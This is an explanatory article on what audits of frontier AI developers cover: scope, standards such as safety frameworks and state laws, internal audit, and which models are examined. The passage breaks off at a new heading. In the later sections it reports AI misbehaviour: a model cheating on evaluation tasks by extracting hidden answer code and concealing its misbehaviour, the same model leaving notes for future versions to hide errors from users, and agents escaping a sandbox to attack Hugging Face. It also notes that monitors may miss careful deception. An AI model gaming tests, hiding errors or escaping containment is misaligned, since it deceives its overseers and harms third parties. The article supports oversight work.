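# What AI developers' safety and compute audits cover, and whether they include downstream use

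## What an audit of an AI developer is, and what its scope specifies

In an audit of an AI developer, people with access to non-public information examine the company's claims, systems or practices against a stated standard. The developers are mostly the few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best current performance. These companies publish safety information such as which dangerous capabilities they test for, how their models scored and what safeguards their products have. Outsiders cannot check most of this because the evidence is in test logs, internal records and computer clusters. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that such material is kept private because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. An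 auditor examines the evidence and reports a conclusion that other people can use without having seen it.

The scope of an audit is what the auditor examined and on what terms. Readers need to know the scope because no auditor examines everything, and they can infer little from the word "audit" alone about how much was examined. A company could announce an audit after an outsider had spent three weeks sending questions to a single model.

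### Assessment, evaluation, verification, audit

*Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025), a report for the US non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, found that people often use "auditing", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (deliberately attacking a system to expose its faults) interchangeably, and then expect different things from the same exercise. In the report's example, a company that uses red-teaming to discover unforeseen harms needs a wide mix of testers who can test however they like, but a company checking whether a particular safeguard works may do better with a few specialists and a fixed protocol.

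*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal with more than forty authors, gives the most careful definitions of audit terms for frontier developers. Verification means confirming a specific claim. If a developer states that it tested a new model for help with biological weapons and that the model scored below the company's danger threshold, the auditor checks the logs to confirm that the tests took place, on that model, with that score. Evaluation means measuring or analysing something, so the auditor might run other tests to find out how much help the model really gives. Assessment covers either activity or both. An audit is a systematic assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims so that others can rely on the result. Someone who tests a public chatbot from home is therefore doing an assessment but not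 an audit. A frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, must also be done by a third party, draw on non-public information, and include both verification and evaluation.

Brundage and colleagues ask for both activities because a company can pass verification alone by making a vague claim, such as that it thought about safety before a release. An internal audit, done by the developer's own staff, can be useful to management, but Brundage and colleagues consider it too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance on its own.

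An audit finding may concern a model, a system or an organisation, and a finding about one need not hold for another. A model is the trained network, in practice a very large file of numbers. A system is one or more models together with the standing instructions, input and output filters, tools and limits on use that the developer puts around them. The organisation is the company that builds both, including its computers, staff and decision-making processes. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still help with harm once somebody places it in software that chains many actions together. Conversely, a model with worrying tendencies may pose little risk behind strong controls.

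### The five parts of a scope

The objects of an audit are the things under examination, which could be a model, a data centre or a committee's decisions. The standard is what the auditor compares them with, for instance a law or the company's own policy. The period fixes the dates that the findings speak for. The evidence is what the auditor could see and do, and the exclusions are what the auditor left out, with the reasons. An invented statement about an invented company has all five:

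> Our findings cover 2 March to 30 April 2026. We examined whether Larkfield followed version 3 of its safety framework when it released the model Alder in its chat app and to business customers. We tested the released version of Alder and a version without safety filters, read the release committee's minutes and interviewed nine employees. We did not examine Birch, a stronger model that Larkfield uses only internally, because the company declined to give us access. We also did not examine copies of Alder that customers have modified, because we lacked time.

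A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it does when it finds them. The objects of this audit are Alder, the products that contain it and the decision to release it. The standard is the framework, so if the framework is weak, a clean result means only that Larkfield followed a weak policy. If Larkfield gives Alder a new tool on 1 May, the finding describes a product that the company no longer offers. The statement also doesn't show that Larkfield as a whole is safe, because it doesn't cover Birch, which may well be the riskiest thing the company owns.

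Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to name the categories of risk it covers and to explain whether each omission was due to scarce resources, irrelevance or a refusal of access. The reason matters because a refusal, unlike a shortage of resources, may be evidence about the company. If a developer refuses access without adequate justification, they want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, as is established practice in other fields of auditing. Bogen also wants auditors to disclose the version of the system they examined and any assumptions behind their work, and she asks evaluators to decide before a test which results would cause concern.

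Some published work already states its terms this way. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, opens with its assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, and a statement that, except where noted, the participating companies withheld nothing from publication that was important to the report's conclusions.

### From training to modified copies

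An audit could examine a model at any of several stages, from training to use by other companies. During *training*, the developer saves successive states of the model, called checkpoints. In *internal deployment*, the company's own staff use the model, perhaps to write code or run experiments, often before anyone else has it and sometimes with no release to follow. The model may also run in the *developer's own products*, such as a chat app. *API customers* are businesses whose software sends requests to the model through an application programming interface and uses the answers in their own products, such as a legal research tool. *Resellers*, such as cloud platforms, offer the model to buyers who may have no direct dealings with the developer. *Modified copies* are made by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new data. They behave differently from the original and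 may have lost its safeguards.

Downstream use is what customers, resellers, later developers and end users do with a model outside the developer's organisation, including what people do in the developer's chat app.

Models don't always follow this chain. A developer may fine-tune a model for one customer, or move a custom version into a data centre that the customer controls. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download its trained parameters, run it and modify it without going through the developer's app or API. How much the developer can see depends on the route. It can log every request to its own chat app. It may know an API customer's traffic without knowing what the customer's product does with the answers, and it has no logs from a copy running on someone else's computer. An auditor who works from the developer's records lacks the same information.

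### How wide an audit should be

Bogen arranges the options for an audit's scope on a scale from open-ended exploration of possible harms to measurement of one harm against one defined benchmark. Narrow audits are good at prompting action because a developer will find it hard to dispute a missed benchmark, but they miss harms that nobody thought to look for.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to treat the whole company as the most important unit, and to cover four categories of risk. Intentional misuse includes cyberattacks, weapons development and fraud. Unintended system behaviour covers anything the system does that neither the developer nor the user wanted, from permanently deleting critical files to escaping human control. Information security covers sabotage and the theft of models or user data. Emergent social phenomena include harms that arise from people's interactions with AI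 systems, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm.

They checked this list against the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms from AI. The list covered every entry except those that involved no frontier system (self-driving cars, for example) and those without very significant harm. This gives some reassurance about the list's coverage, but known incidents are a poor guide to unknown ones, and the theft of a model or misbehavior by a model used internally may never appear in the database. The list also deliberately excludes AI's gradual effects on society, such as economic upheaval or the decline of human skills.

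They argue that the unit of an audit should be the company, because a narrower audit risks what they call an abstraction error, which is judging a whole by one part or by a simplified version of it. They describe four ways an auditor can be right about the tested model but wrong about the company. First, developers run many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product, so a good result for the main model may coexist with a much worse one elsewhere. Second, an engineer may relax a filter or switch on a new tool, after which earlier results no longer apply even though the model itself hasn't changed. Third, components that pass separately can fail in combination. Fourth, a company may protect its public interface well but leave the servers that store its models exposed, so that a thief could take a model without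 any of the safeguards the auditor tested.

Brundage and colleagues would have auditors study computing hardware and governance alongside models and systems. Studying governance shows auditors who decides what, and under which pressures. Hardware is included because even an undisclosed large training run uses a great deal of computing power, so a gap in the company's records of that power may point to a model that nobody mentioned to the auditor.

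A narrow audit therefore cannot support a conclusion about the whole company, though it can still be useful. Brundage and colleagues accept that a single audit may concentrate on one area if the report places its conclusions in the wider context and lists its assumptions. They consider only closed-weight models, because their scheme is largely about obtaining access that only the developer can grant, and because safeguards and governance look quite different once anyone can download the model. They also place the audit "upstream", so it mostly covers the developer itself and leaves out firms that merely build on another company's model. Their reasons are that one improvement at the developer benefits every product that depends on it, and that an audit of a downstream firm would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the underlying model. For particular high-risk settings, they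 point to separate assessments by sector.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers, approaches outside assessment in terms of what a developer needs. It describes member firms bringing in outsiders "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". Outsiders may confirm the developer's work by re-running tests or checking whether the results justify the safety claim. They may instead try different methods on the same model, or provide expertise the company lacks, for instance in biosecurity. How much outside assessment a model needs depends partly on how close it is to a dangerous capability threshold. A targeted check may be enough for a model well below the threshold.

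The Forum's reasons are mostly practical. Repeating a full set of tests takes time and computing power. Deep access puts training data and models at risk, so the Forum would give assessors only the minimum information they need. Few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely, and their results are hard to compare without technical standards. A company's own teams also know its systems best, and the Forum treats outside work as a complement to theirs.

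Cost seems to be the weakest of these constraints. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a months-long audit that examines company practices might cost $1 million or more, which is little for a company that trains frontier models. The shortage of people is harder to overcome. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team must match the development team role for role, because auditors cannot audit a role they do not understand. A company-wide audit that met this standard would need many specialists.

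None of this explains why the developer should choose. If outsiders examine a model more closely as it nears a threshold, and the developer's own tests determine how near it is, then tests that wrongly place the model further away also reduce the scrutiny that might have caught the mistake. The Forum concedes that document reviews have a related weakness, because documents describe the intended design and may not show how the system performs in operation.

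The two positions only partly conflict, because the Forum's report came out five months earlier and expressly leaves aside broader auditing and regulatory compliance. Both sides have a stake in the question. The Forum represents the companies being examined, while several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that conduct such examinations, including METR. Bogen helps separate the dispute over breadth from the one over independence by treating them as two scales. Independence, in her account, concerns who controls which systems are included, which questions the assessor may ask, and what becomes public. A narrow audit whose limits the auditor chose and explained may deserve more trust than a wider one whose limits the developer set.

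### From pre-release tests to embedded evaluators

Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that outsiders often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo, which has a stake because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, objects that severe risks can arise during internal use long before then, that many depend on the company's controls as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise a test. METR's *Featured Research*, a dated list of its work, shows how the subjects of its reviews have changed. In October 2025 METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage risk, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at the lowest of their four assurance levels. In March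 2026 it tested Anthropic's internal monitoring by attacking it; in May it published the pilot on AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI; and in August it investigated how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that outside evaluators work inside frontier companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic then signed the White House Accord, which promises outside auditors or evaluators, and by 15 October had started to give a METR team employee-like access. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Altman had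 promised.

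## What the developer is measured against

The standard an auditor applies limits what the audit can find, however good the auditor's access. Suppose a developer has promised to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but has promised nothing about cyberattacks. An auditor who checks whether the company keeps its promises would catch a skipped biology test, but would have no breach to report even after seeing the model break into somebody else's computers.

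Standards for frontier developers come from the developers' claims about their models, their own safety frameworks, and outside rules. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, applied two of these standards to the same models. Automated R&D here means AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. These findings don't conflict, because a warning threshold is meant to be crossed before the danger arrives. But a reader who saw only one of them might think that all was well, or that Anthropic had missed an alarm.

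### The developer's own claims

A risk report is a developer's periodic written case that the risks from its models are acceptable. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a post on the forum LessWrong, summarises the dangers covered in Anthropic's August 2026 report as misaligned models (models that act against their developer's intentions), automated R&D, and chemical or biological weapons.

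Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the case about misalignment into eight numbered claims, which gives an auditor specific claims to test. One is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has failed to notice is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, but two of them conclude only that such misalignment is "unlikely", and the other two that it is "somewhat unlikely". Several weaker claims can support a stronger one only if they are fairly independent. If models often recognise when they are under test, for example, past experience and the latest test results could both be misleading in the same way, a possibility Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument. An auditor could usefully examine in depth whether the four claims justify the stronger one.

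This part of the case covers customer use only briefly. Anthropic claims that known forms of misalignment, and forms that appear only in particular contexts, are less likely to cause catastrophic harm through external use than through internal use. An auditor who used the eight claims as the standard would examine customer use about as far as needed to check that comparison.

An auditor can test whether a claim is true or whether the company has given good enough reasons for it. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated R&D. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR first reviewed the text it received and then, as it explained in May, updated its review to cover the changes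 it expected Anthropic to make. The updated review still found the support inadequate. METR's finding was about the argument, and the risk itself may well have been as low as Anthropic thought.

Which of these tests an auditor can apply depends on the evidence it has. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and described the review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the report can judge whether its reasoning is coherent, but they have to take the underlying test results on trust. For the November review of the R&D section, METR also had extensive non-public data.

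The drawback of measuring a developer against its own claims is that the developer chooses what to claim. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, adds some pressure to be accurate by prohibiting false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, legislators narrowed this prohibition to exempt statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can therefore break the law by claiming something it has no grounds to believe, but it takes little legal risk by claiming less.

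### The developer's own safety framework

A safety framework is harder to tailor to a particular model, because the company writes it before it knows how that model will behave. Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), dates from September 2023. The company rewrote it as version 3.0 in February 2026, and it had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work, rules for risk reports and their external review, and a section on governance.

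In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because Anthropic can change its contents at any time. He thinks its most important parts are the regular risk reports, the roadmap, and the points at which senior executives, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust (an outside body that helps choose the board) can veto a big advance in capabilities. If he is right, an auditor can check whether the reports appeared on time and whether the right people approved a decision, but will find it much harder to say that Anthropic broke the policy by going ahead with a model.

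Thresholds are the most testable part of such a framework, but even they need interpretation. *AI hallucinating misleading information* quotes the RSP's test for automated R&D as "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress". Anthropic's August report did not consider this test met. METR then published a wider investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the acceleration.

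It is unclear whether this counts as a doubling. AI tools may already have been helping researchers in 2024 and 2025, in which case the rate before any AI assistance was lower than METR's baseline and the true speed-up is more than twofold. But perhaps only the speed-up that AI causes should count. If AI accounts for 60% of the extra speed, it has raised the rate by a factor of about 1.6. METR's range is also wide enough on its own to allow either answer. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the investigation alongside the RSP and thought Anthropic had apparently crossed the policy's threshold of "dramatic acceleration". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He promised a report on where the company stands against the RSP, so Anthropic will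 also be interpreting its own threshold.

The threshold had also changed by then. Anthropic's August report lists updated thresholds for automated R&D and for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes since its previous report. There may have been good reasons for both changes, and Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing that it made them. But a clean result under the old threshold doesn't establish the same thing as a clean result under the new one, and an auditor who reports only the later result hides this from the reader. The auditor can easily fix this by naming the version of the framework, setting out what changed during the period and, where it matters, also giving the result under the old wording.

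External review under the RSP also depends on someone choosing to request it. Version 3.2, which took effect in April, authorised the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request outside review of risk reports, according to Anthropic's record of changes. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report. METR reviewed two sections of that report under other arrangements.

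### Anthropic's second framework

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Anthropic uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while the RSP remains a voluntary policy that may go beyond the law or differ from it. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported that Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out its compliance plans, on 19 December 2025, less than two weeks before the law took effect.

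The two differ in the risks they cover. Anthropic says the compliance framework covers cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; the protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model); and the response to safety incidents. Anthropic's risk report under the RSP doesn't list cyberattacks among its three main dangers, but it does list automated R&D, which the company's summary of the compliance framework doesn't mention. An auditor hired to check legal compliance might therefore never examine the question of automated R&D, on which METR spent months.

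Critics have focused on internal deployment. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, described the compliance framework as a weaker supplement to the RSP with "no binding provisions whatsoever on internal deployments". Mowshowitz published this criticism with a long reply from Dario Amodei. In Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei argued that both the changes to the RSP and the compliance framework were necessary for flexibility.

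SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use, and how it reviews its safeguards when deciding to use a model extensively inside the company. A framework that ignored internal use would break the law, so the charge that frameworks leave it out entirely is implausible. But Calvin's complaint concerns binding provisions, and a company can describe its approach without accepting any limit. If a company writes "We review the risks before wide internal use," it can carry out an alarming review and then proceed. If it writes "We will not begin wide internal use until the safety committee approves it in writing," an auditor can find that it broke the rule. SB 53 obliges a developer to follow the framework it publishes, so how much the law can hold the developer to depends on which kind of provision the framework contains.

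The need for flexibility is a reasonable defence of vague technical provisions, since a fixed test for a dangerous capability could be obsolete within a year. It is a weaker defence of vague rules about who must approve a decision, because specific rules of that kind go out of date slowly and are easy to keep.

Anthropic does address internal use. Its August report has a section on the review before internal deployment and a long appendix on how the company monitors its own staff's use of its models. Anthropic writes that report under its voluntary policy, which is the document it is freer to change. By law, developers must also send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state. According to the Assembly's analysis, legislators removed those assessments from public disclosure and made the summaries confidential, so outsiders can't compare them with what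 the company publishes.

### Rules from outside

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Governments that act early may entrench bad rules, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The law responds by making companies produce evidence. It lets companies design their own safety practices, requires them to disclose the basis for them, and gives government bodies a role in verifying the disclosures. Singer and colleagues think California still needs more people who can assess these companies. They are sympathetic to the law, and one of the report's writers now works at Anthropic and a member of its advisory group at OpenAI, both of which the law regulates.

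Earlier versions of SB 53 required third-party audits, but lawmakers removed that requirement in September 2025, shortly before the bill passed. On third-party assessment, the final law requires only disclosure, so a developer that used no outside evaluators could comply by saying so. A developer's framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess risks and safeguards, and its reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators were involved.

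The table compares SB 53 with the other rules. Each law has its own test for whether a developer is large enough to be covered, usually based partly on computing power.

| Rule | Applies to | What it demands | From | Independent audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers | An independent audit every year | 2028 | Required |
| California SB 53 | Mainly large frontier developers | Published framework and reports on new models; incident reports to the state within 15 days; confidential summaries on internal use | January 2026 | Not required; disclosure only |
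| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Published safety framework; incident reports to the state within 72 hours | January 2027 | Not required; disclosure only |
| California SB 813 | Developers that volunteer | Certification by private bodies that the state approves | Introduced in 2025 | Voluntary |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Enrolment with a state agency | Introduced in 2025 | Regulates auditors; does not itself order audits |
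| EU Code of Practice, safety and security chapter | Developers that sign it | Own checks on risk management, reported to the board; outside model evaluations, with exceptions; public summaries where needed to address risk | August 2025 | Evaluation required, but no audit of the whole company |
| White House Accord | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, internal checks, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee; no duty to publish | September 2026 | Promised, but not legally binding |

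Only Illinois legally requires developers to undergo independent audits, starting in 2028. Until then, frontier developers in the United States admit auditors voluntarily, even if they must disclose information about them afterwards.

The two California bills concern the supply of auditors. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. That protection would give developers a reason to seek certification, but certifiers would also have a reason to compete for clients by being lenient, so much would depend on how strictly the state supervised them. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors. Companies and regulators could use it to find auditors and check who they are, but it wouldn't specify what auditors must examine.

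Companies can use the EU's Code of Practice to show that they meet the EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. Separate EU rules cover those who modify somebody else's model. The Code's safety and security chapter comes closer to an audit than California's law does. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find a suitable evaluator. In Brundage and colleagues' terms, this is evaluation without verification, because the outsiders test the model but have no general duty to check the company's other claims. The exception for unavailable evaluators may matter in practice, because few organisations can do the work.

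State rules may not last. Calvin's complaints include a draft federal bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which he says would override significant parts of state law. Anthropic's earlier proposal for federal legislation, set out with its compliance framework, would have required published frameworks, reports on new models and protection for whistleblowers. Its core tenets did not include independent audits.

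### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, promises outside examination. An analysis in the National Law Review describes four layers of oversight. The first is the company's own controls, which monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with particular attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and that the problems they reveal are fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. Fourth, an independent committee of the board oversees the internal and external reports.

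The accord names subjects for the controls to address but sets no level that they must reach, so the company decides what "as intended" means, and outside auditors measure the controls against the company's own standard. For example, if a developer builds a monitor to flag only the most blatant hacking attempts by its models, an auditor who finds that it catches all of them can truthfully report that it operates as intended, even though it ignores subtler attempts.

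The accord also does not specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or which methods auditors should use, and it does not require publication. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different rigour. She adds that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for approval of the whole system. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but the gaps she describes are plain from the accord's terms. The accord suggests that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time, and a legislature that did so would have to fill these gaps.

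### The auditors on the payroll

The accord's second layer has long existed outside AI. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have an internal audit function, a team that examines how the organisation manages its risks and reports directly to the board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes what such a team could do at a frontier developer. It starts from Commitment 8 of the EU Code, which asks signatories to make somebody responsible for checking that their risk management is adequate and to report the results to the board or a similar body. The Code doesn't specify who does the checking, and an internal audit function is one way to meet the commitment.

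Gomez and colleagues divide the possible scope of an audit into model, system and governance levels. If a developer worries that customers will use its model to write malicious code, model-level auditors check whether the model and its filters block such requests, even from people trying hard to get around them. System-level auditors examine the controls around the model, such as whether logs capture suspicious requests, whether alarms reach someone who can act on them, and who can access the model without its filters. Governance-level auditors examine decisions, such as whether the safety committee saw the test results beforehand and whether anyone could have stopped the release.

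| Level | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Disruption to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Quickly | High | High |
| System | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Slowly | Low | Low |
| All three together | Slowly | High | Medium |

Gomez and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, not on measurements at any company, but the pattern makes sense. New ways to trick a model appear all the time, while a committee's powers may stay the same for years. Model-level audits give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities but none about the risk of theft. Governance audits are cheap and their findings stay valid for longer, but they are the easiest to pass with good paperwork. A committee may meet on schedule and keep full minutes without ever seeing a test that could reveal a problem. Gomez and colleagues favour combining levels because an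 audit at one level may reveal weaknesses that another misses.

Research from December 2025 found that outside examination of frontier developers still mostly covered particular models and safeguards, along with standard security certificates, with little evidence that it extended to company-wide governance or compliance with safety frameworks. METR's work since then has begun to fill part of that gap at Anthropic. Internal auditors could go further than most outsiders because they are always there. Gomez and colleagues cite a major model release roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would come after about three releases, whereas a permanent team could examine each one.

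Such a team can include outsiders. Gomez and colleagues discuss a mixed arrangement in which a chief audit executive inside the company runs the work and brings in specialists. Employees can then handle the most sensitive material, while the specialists supply skills and some distance from management. The team still bases its plan of work on the company's own view of its risks, and the board must approve the plan. If the board has overlooked a danger, the auditors may have no mandate to look for it. They can usefully tell the board when the company is failing to follow its policies, but people outside the company have little reason to treat the auditors' approval as proof that the policies are good.

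### Passing by writing a weak framework

Most of these standards share a weakness, which is that the developer helps set them. SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, the accord tests controls against the company's intentions, and internal auditors usually start from company policy. A developer could promise very little, keep its promise and receive a clean report. Legal duties can even encourage this. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it listed among the law's provisions financial penalties for companies that fail to honour the commitments in their frameworks. A cautious lawyer would respond by putting fewer commitments in the framework. Under such a law, one would expect a company to keep a more ambitious voluntary document alongside its legal one, whatever Anthropic's actual motives were.

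Defenders of the approach can reply that publication limits how weak a framework can be. SB 53 prescribes the subjects a framework must address, so a developer can't leave out internal use or the security of its models. Rivals, journalists and legislators can compare one company's framework with another's and ask why it promises less. Anthropic also argues that a legal duty to publish prevents companies from quietly abandoning their practices when competition intensifies. These are real advantages over having no framework, but they depend on readers being able to tell a weak provision from a strong one, and two companies may both promise "appropriate safeguards" while doing very different things.

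An auditor can go beyond checking compliance and judge the developer's evidence and policies. METR's review of the February report found that Anthropic's evidence did not support its conclusion, and METR did not need to show that the company had broken any rule. In November METR gave its own view of both the risk and the threshold. An auditor who worked this way could report that a developer had followed its policy and that the policy was inadequate. Brundage and colleagues include this kind of judgment in their definition of a frontier AI audit, which requires evaluation as well as verification.

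This reply works only if the terms of the audit allow the second judgement. The accord doesn't guarantee that they will, and a company that wants an easy result can hire an auditor only to confirm compliance. Even an auditor with a wider mandate has to define "adequate", and experts disagree about that, as the argument over a doubling in research speed shows. If the auditor publishes its judgement with reasons, experts can at least debate them. A certificate of compliance with a weak framework gives them no such reasons, so a buyer or legislator who sees one should ask for the framework before being reassured by it.

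## Which models and internal uses are examined

An auditor can apply a standard only to the models it can examine. Besides the finished model that customers see, these may include checkpoints, versions without safeguards, models the company never releases, and AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks on their own) that the company's staff use.

Outsiders have mostly examined finished models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, all of which eventually became available to the public. METR wrote three of these reports without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models that were already public, and it could not have examined an unreleased model that way.

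### One finished model

On 26 June 2026 METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had given it:

- the final checkpoint, through an API;
- a "railfree" version, which by its name lacked the usual guardrails;
- the model's raw chain of thought, meaning the reasoning it writes out before it answers;
- a guide for outside assessors to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent;
- updated answers to a questionnaire from METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report.

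The list contains no earlier checkpoints or training records. METR knew about OpenAI's internal use of the model only from the questionnaire answers and from incidents that OpenAI shared.

METR tried to measure the model's time horizon. This is the length of task the model completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had run in the same test software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure gave an estimate of about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours), counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, and excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR considered none of these a robust measurement.

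The outside evaluator still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion is plausible, but the evaluator had to rely on OpenAI's own numbers for the central question.

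METR focused much more on the model's capabilities than on its alignment, because it thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss of control for current models. It noticed that the model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but found this somewhat reassuring, reasoning that if OpenAI's monitoring catches crude misbehaviour, it would probably also catch something worse, such as systematic power-seeking. However, monitors that catch clumsy deception may miss careful deception. METR warned that it might worry more if later models misbehaved less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. An evaluator needs deep access to internal systems to tell whether a model is behaving well or hiding its misbehaviour, and METR thinks a traditional pre-release test cannot settle the question.

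### Safeguards and tools

Testing a model with its safeguards on shows what a customer could get from it. If the model refuses to help with a pathogen, the assessor learns that the refusal works but not how much the model could have helped. Testing a version without safeguards shows how much help someone could get by stealing the model or getting around its refusals. But this overstates the danger from ordinary customers, so an assessor needs both tests.

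OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside organisations tested GPT-5 for cyber and biological risks with and without its safeguards. OpenAI also gave biology experts a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, however harmful. The experts tried their own scenarios and scored how much the model would help a specialist compared with a novice. At the time, OpenAI by default gave assessors models that it intended to release or that were ready for production. It made exceptions such as these where it judged that an evaluation needed deeper access.

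Audit results can also depend on the software around the model. METR ran GPT-5.6 Sol in a harness, a program that lets a model issue commands, read the results and try again. METR believes that a harness's prompts and the wording of tasks can influence how often a model cheats. The same model might therefore cheat more or less in Codex, or in the tools that OpenAI's researchers use every day. This makes an audit report hard to apply to other products if it names the model but not the harness. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists wider coverage of different harnesses among the improvements the company is working on.

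### Before the final version

In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI stated that outside assessors of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as launch candidates. This access is better than seeing only the final version, but an assessor with one or two checkpoints can't tell when a behaviour appeared or what caused it.

Behaviour can change considerably during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint work with OpenAI which found that models can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as this training continues. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI has also reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, during training, began to leave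 instructions advising its future versions to hide errors from the user. An assessor with only the final checkpoint could not have traced how that behaviour started.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the strongest evidence for examining models earlier in development. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of AI agents. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that the agents escaped their isolated environment, found an unauthorised way to communicate and coordinated an attack that lasted several days. Apollo Research argues that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The victim was another company, but no customer had any part in the attack, so an audit limited to released products would not have covered it.

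### Six days at OpenAI

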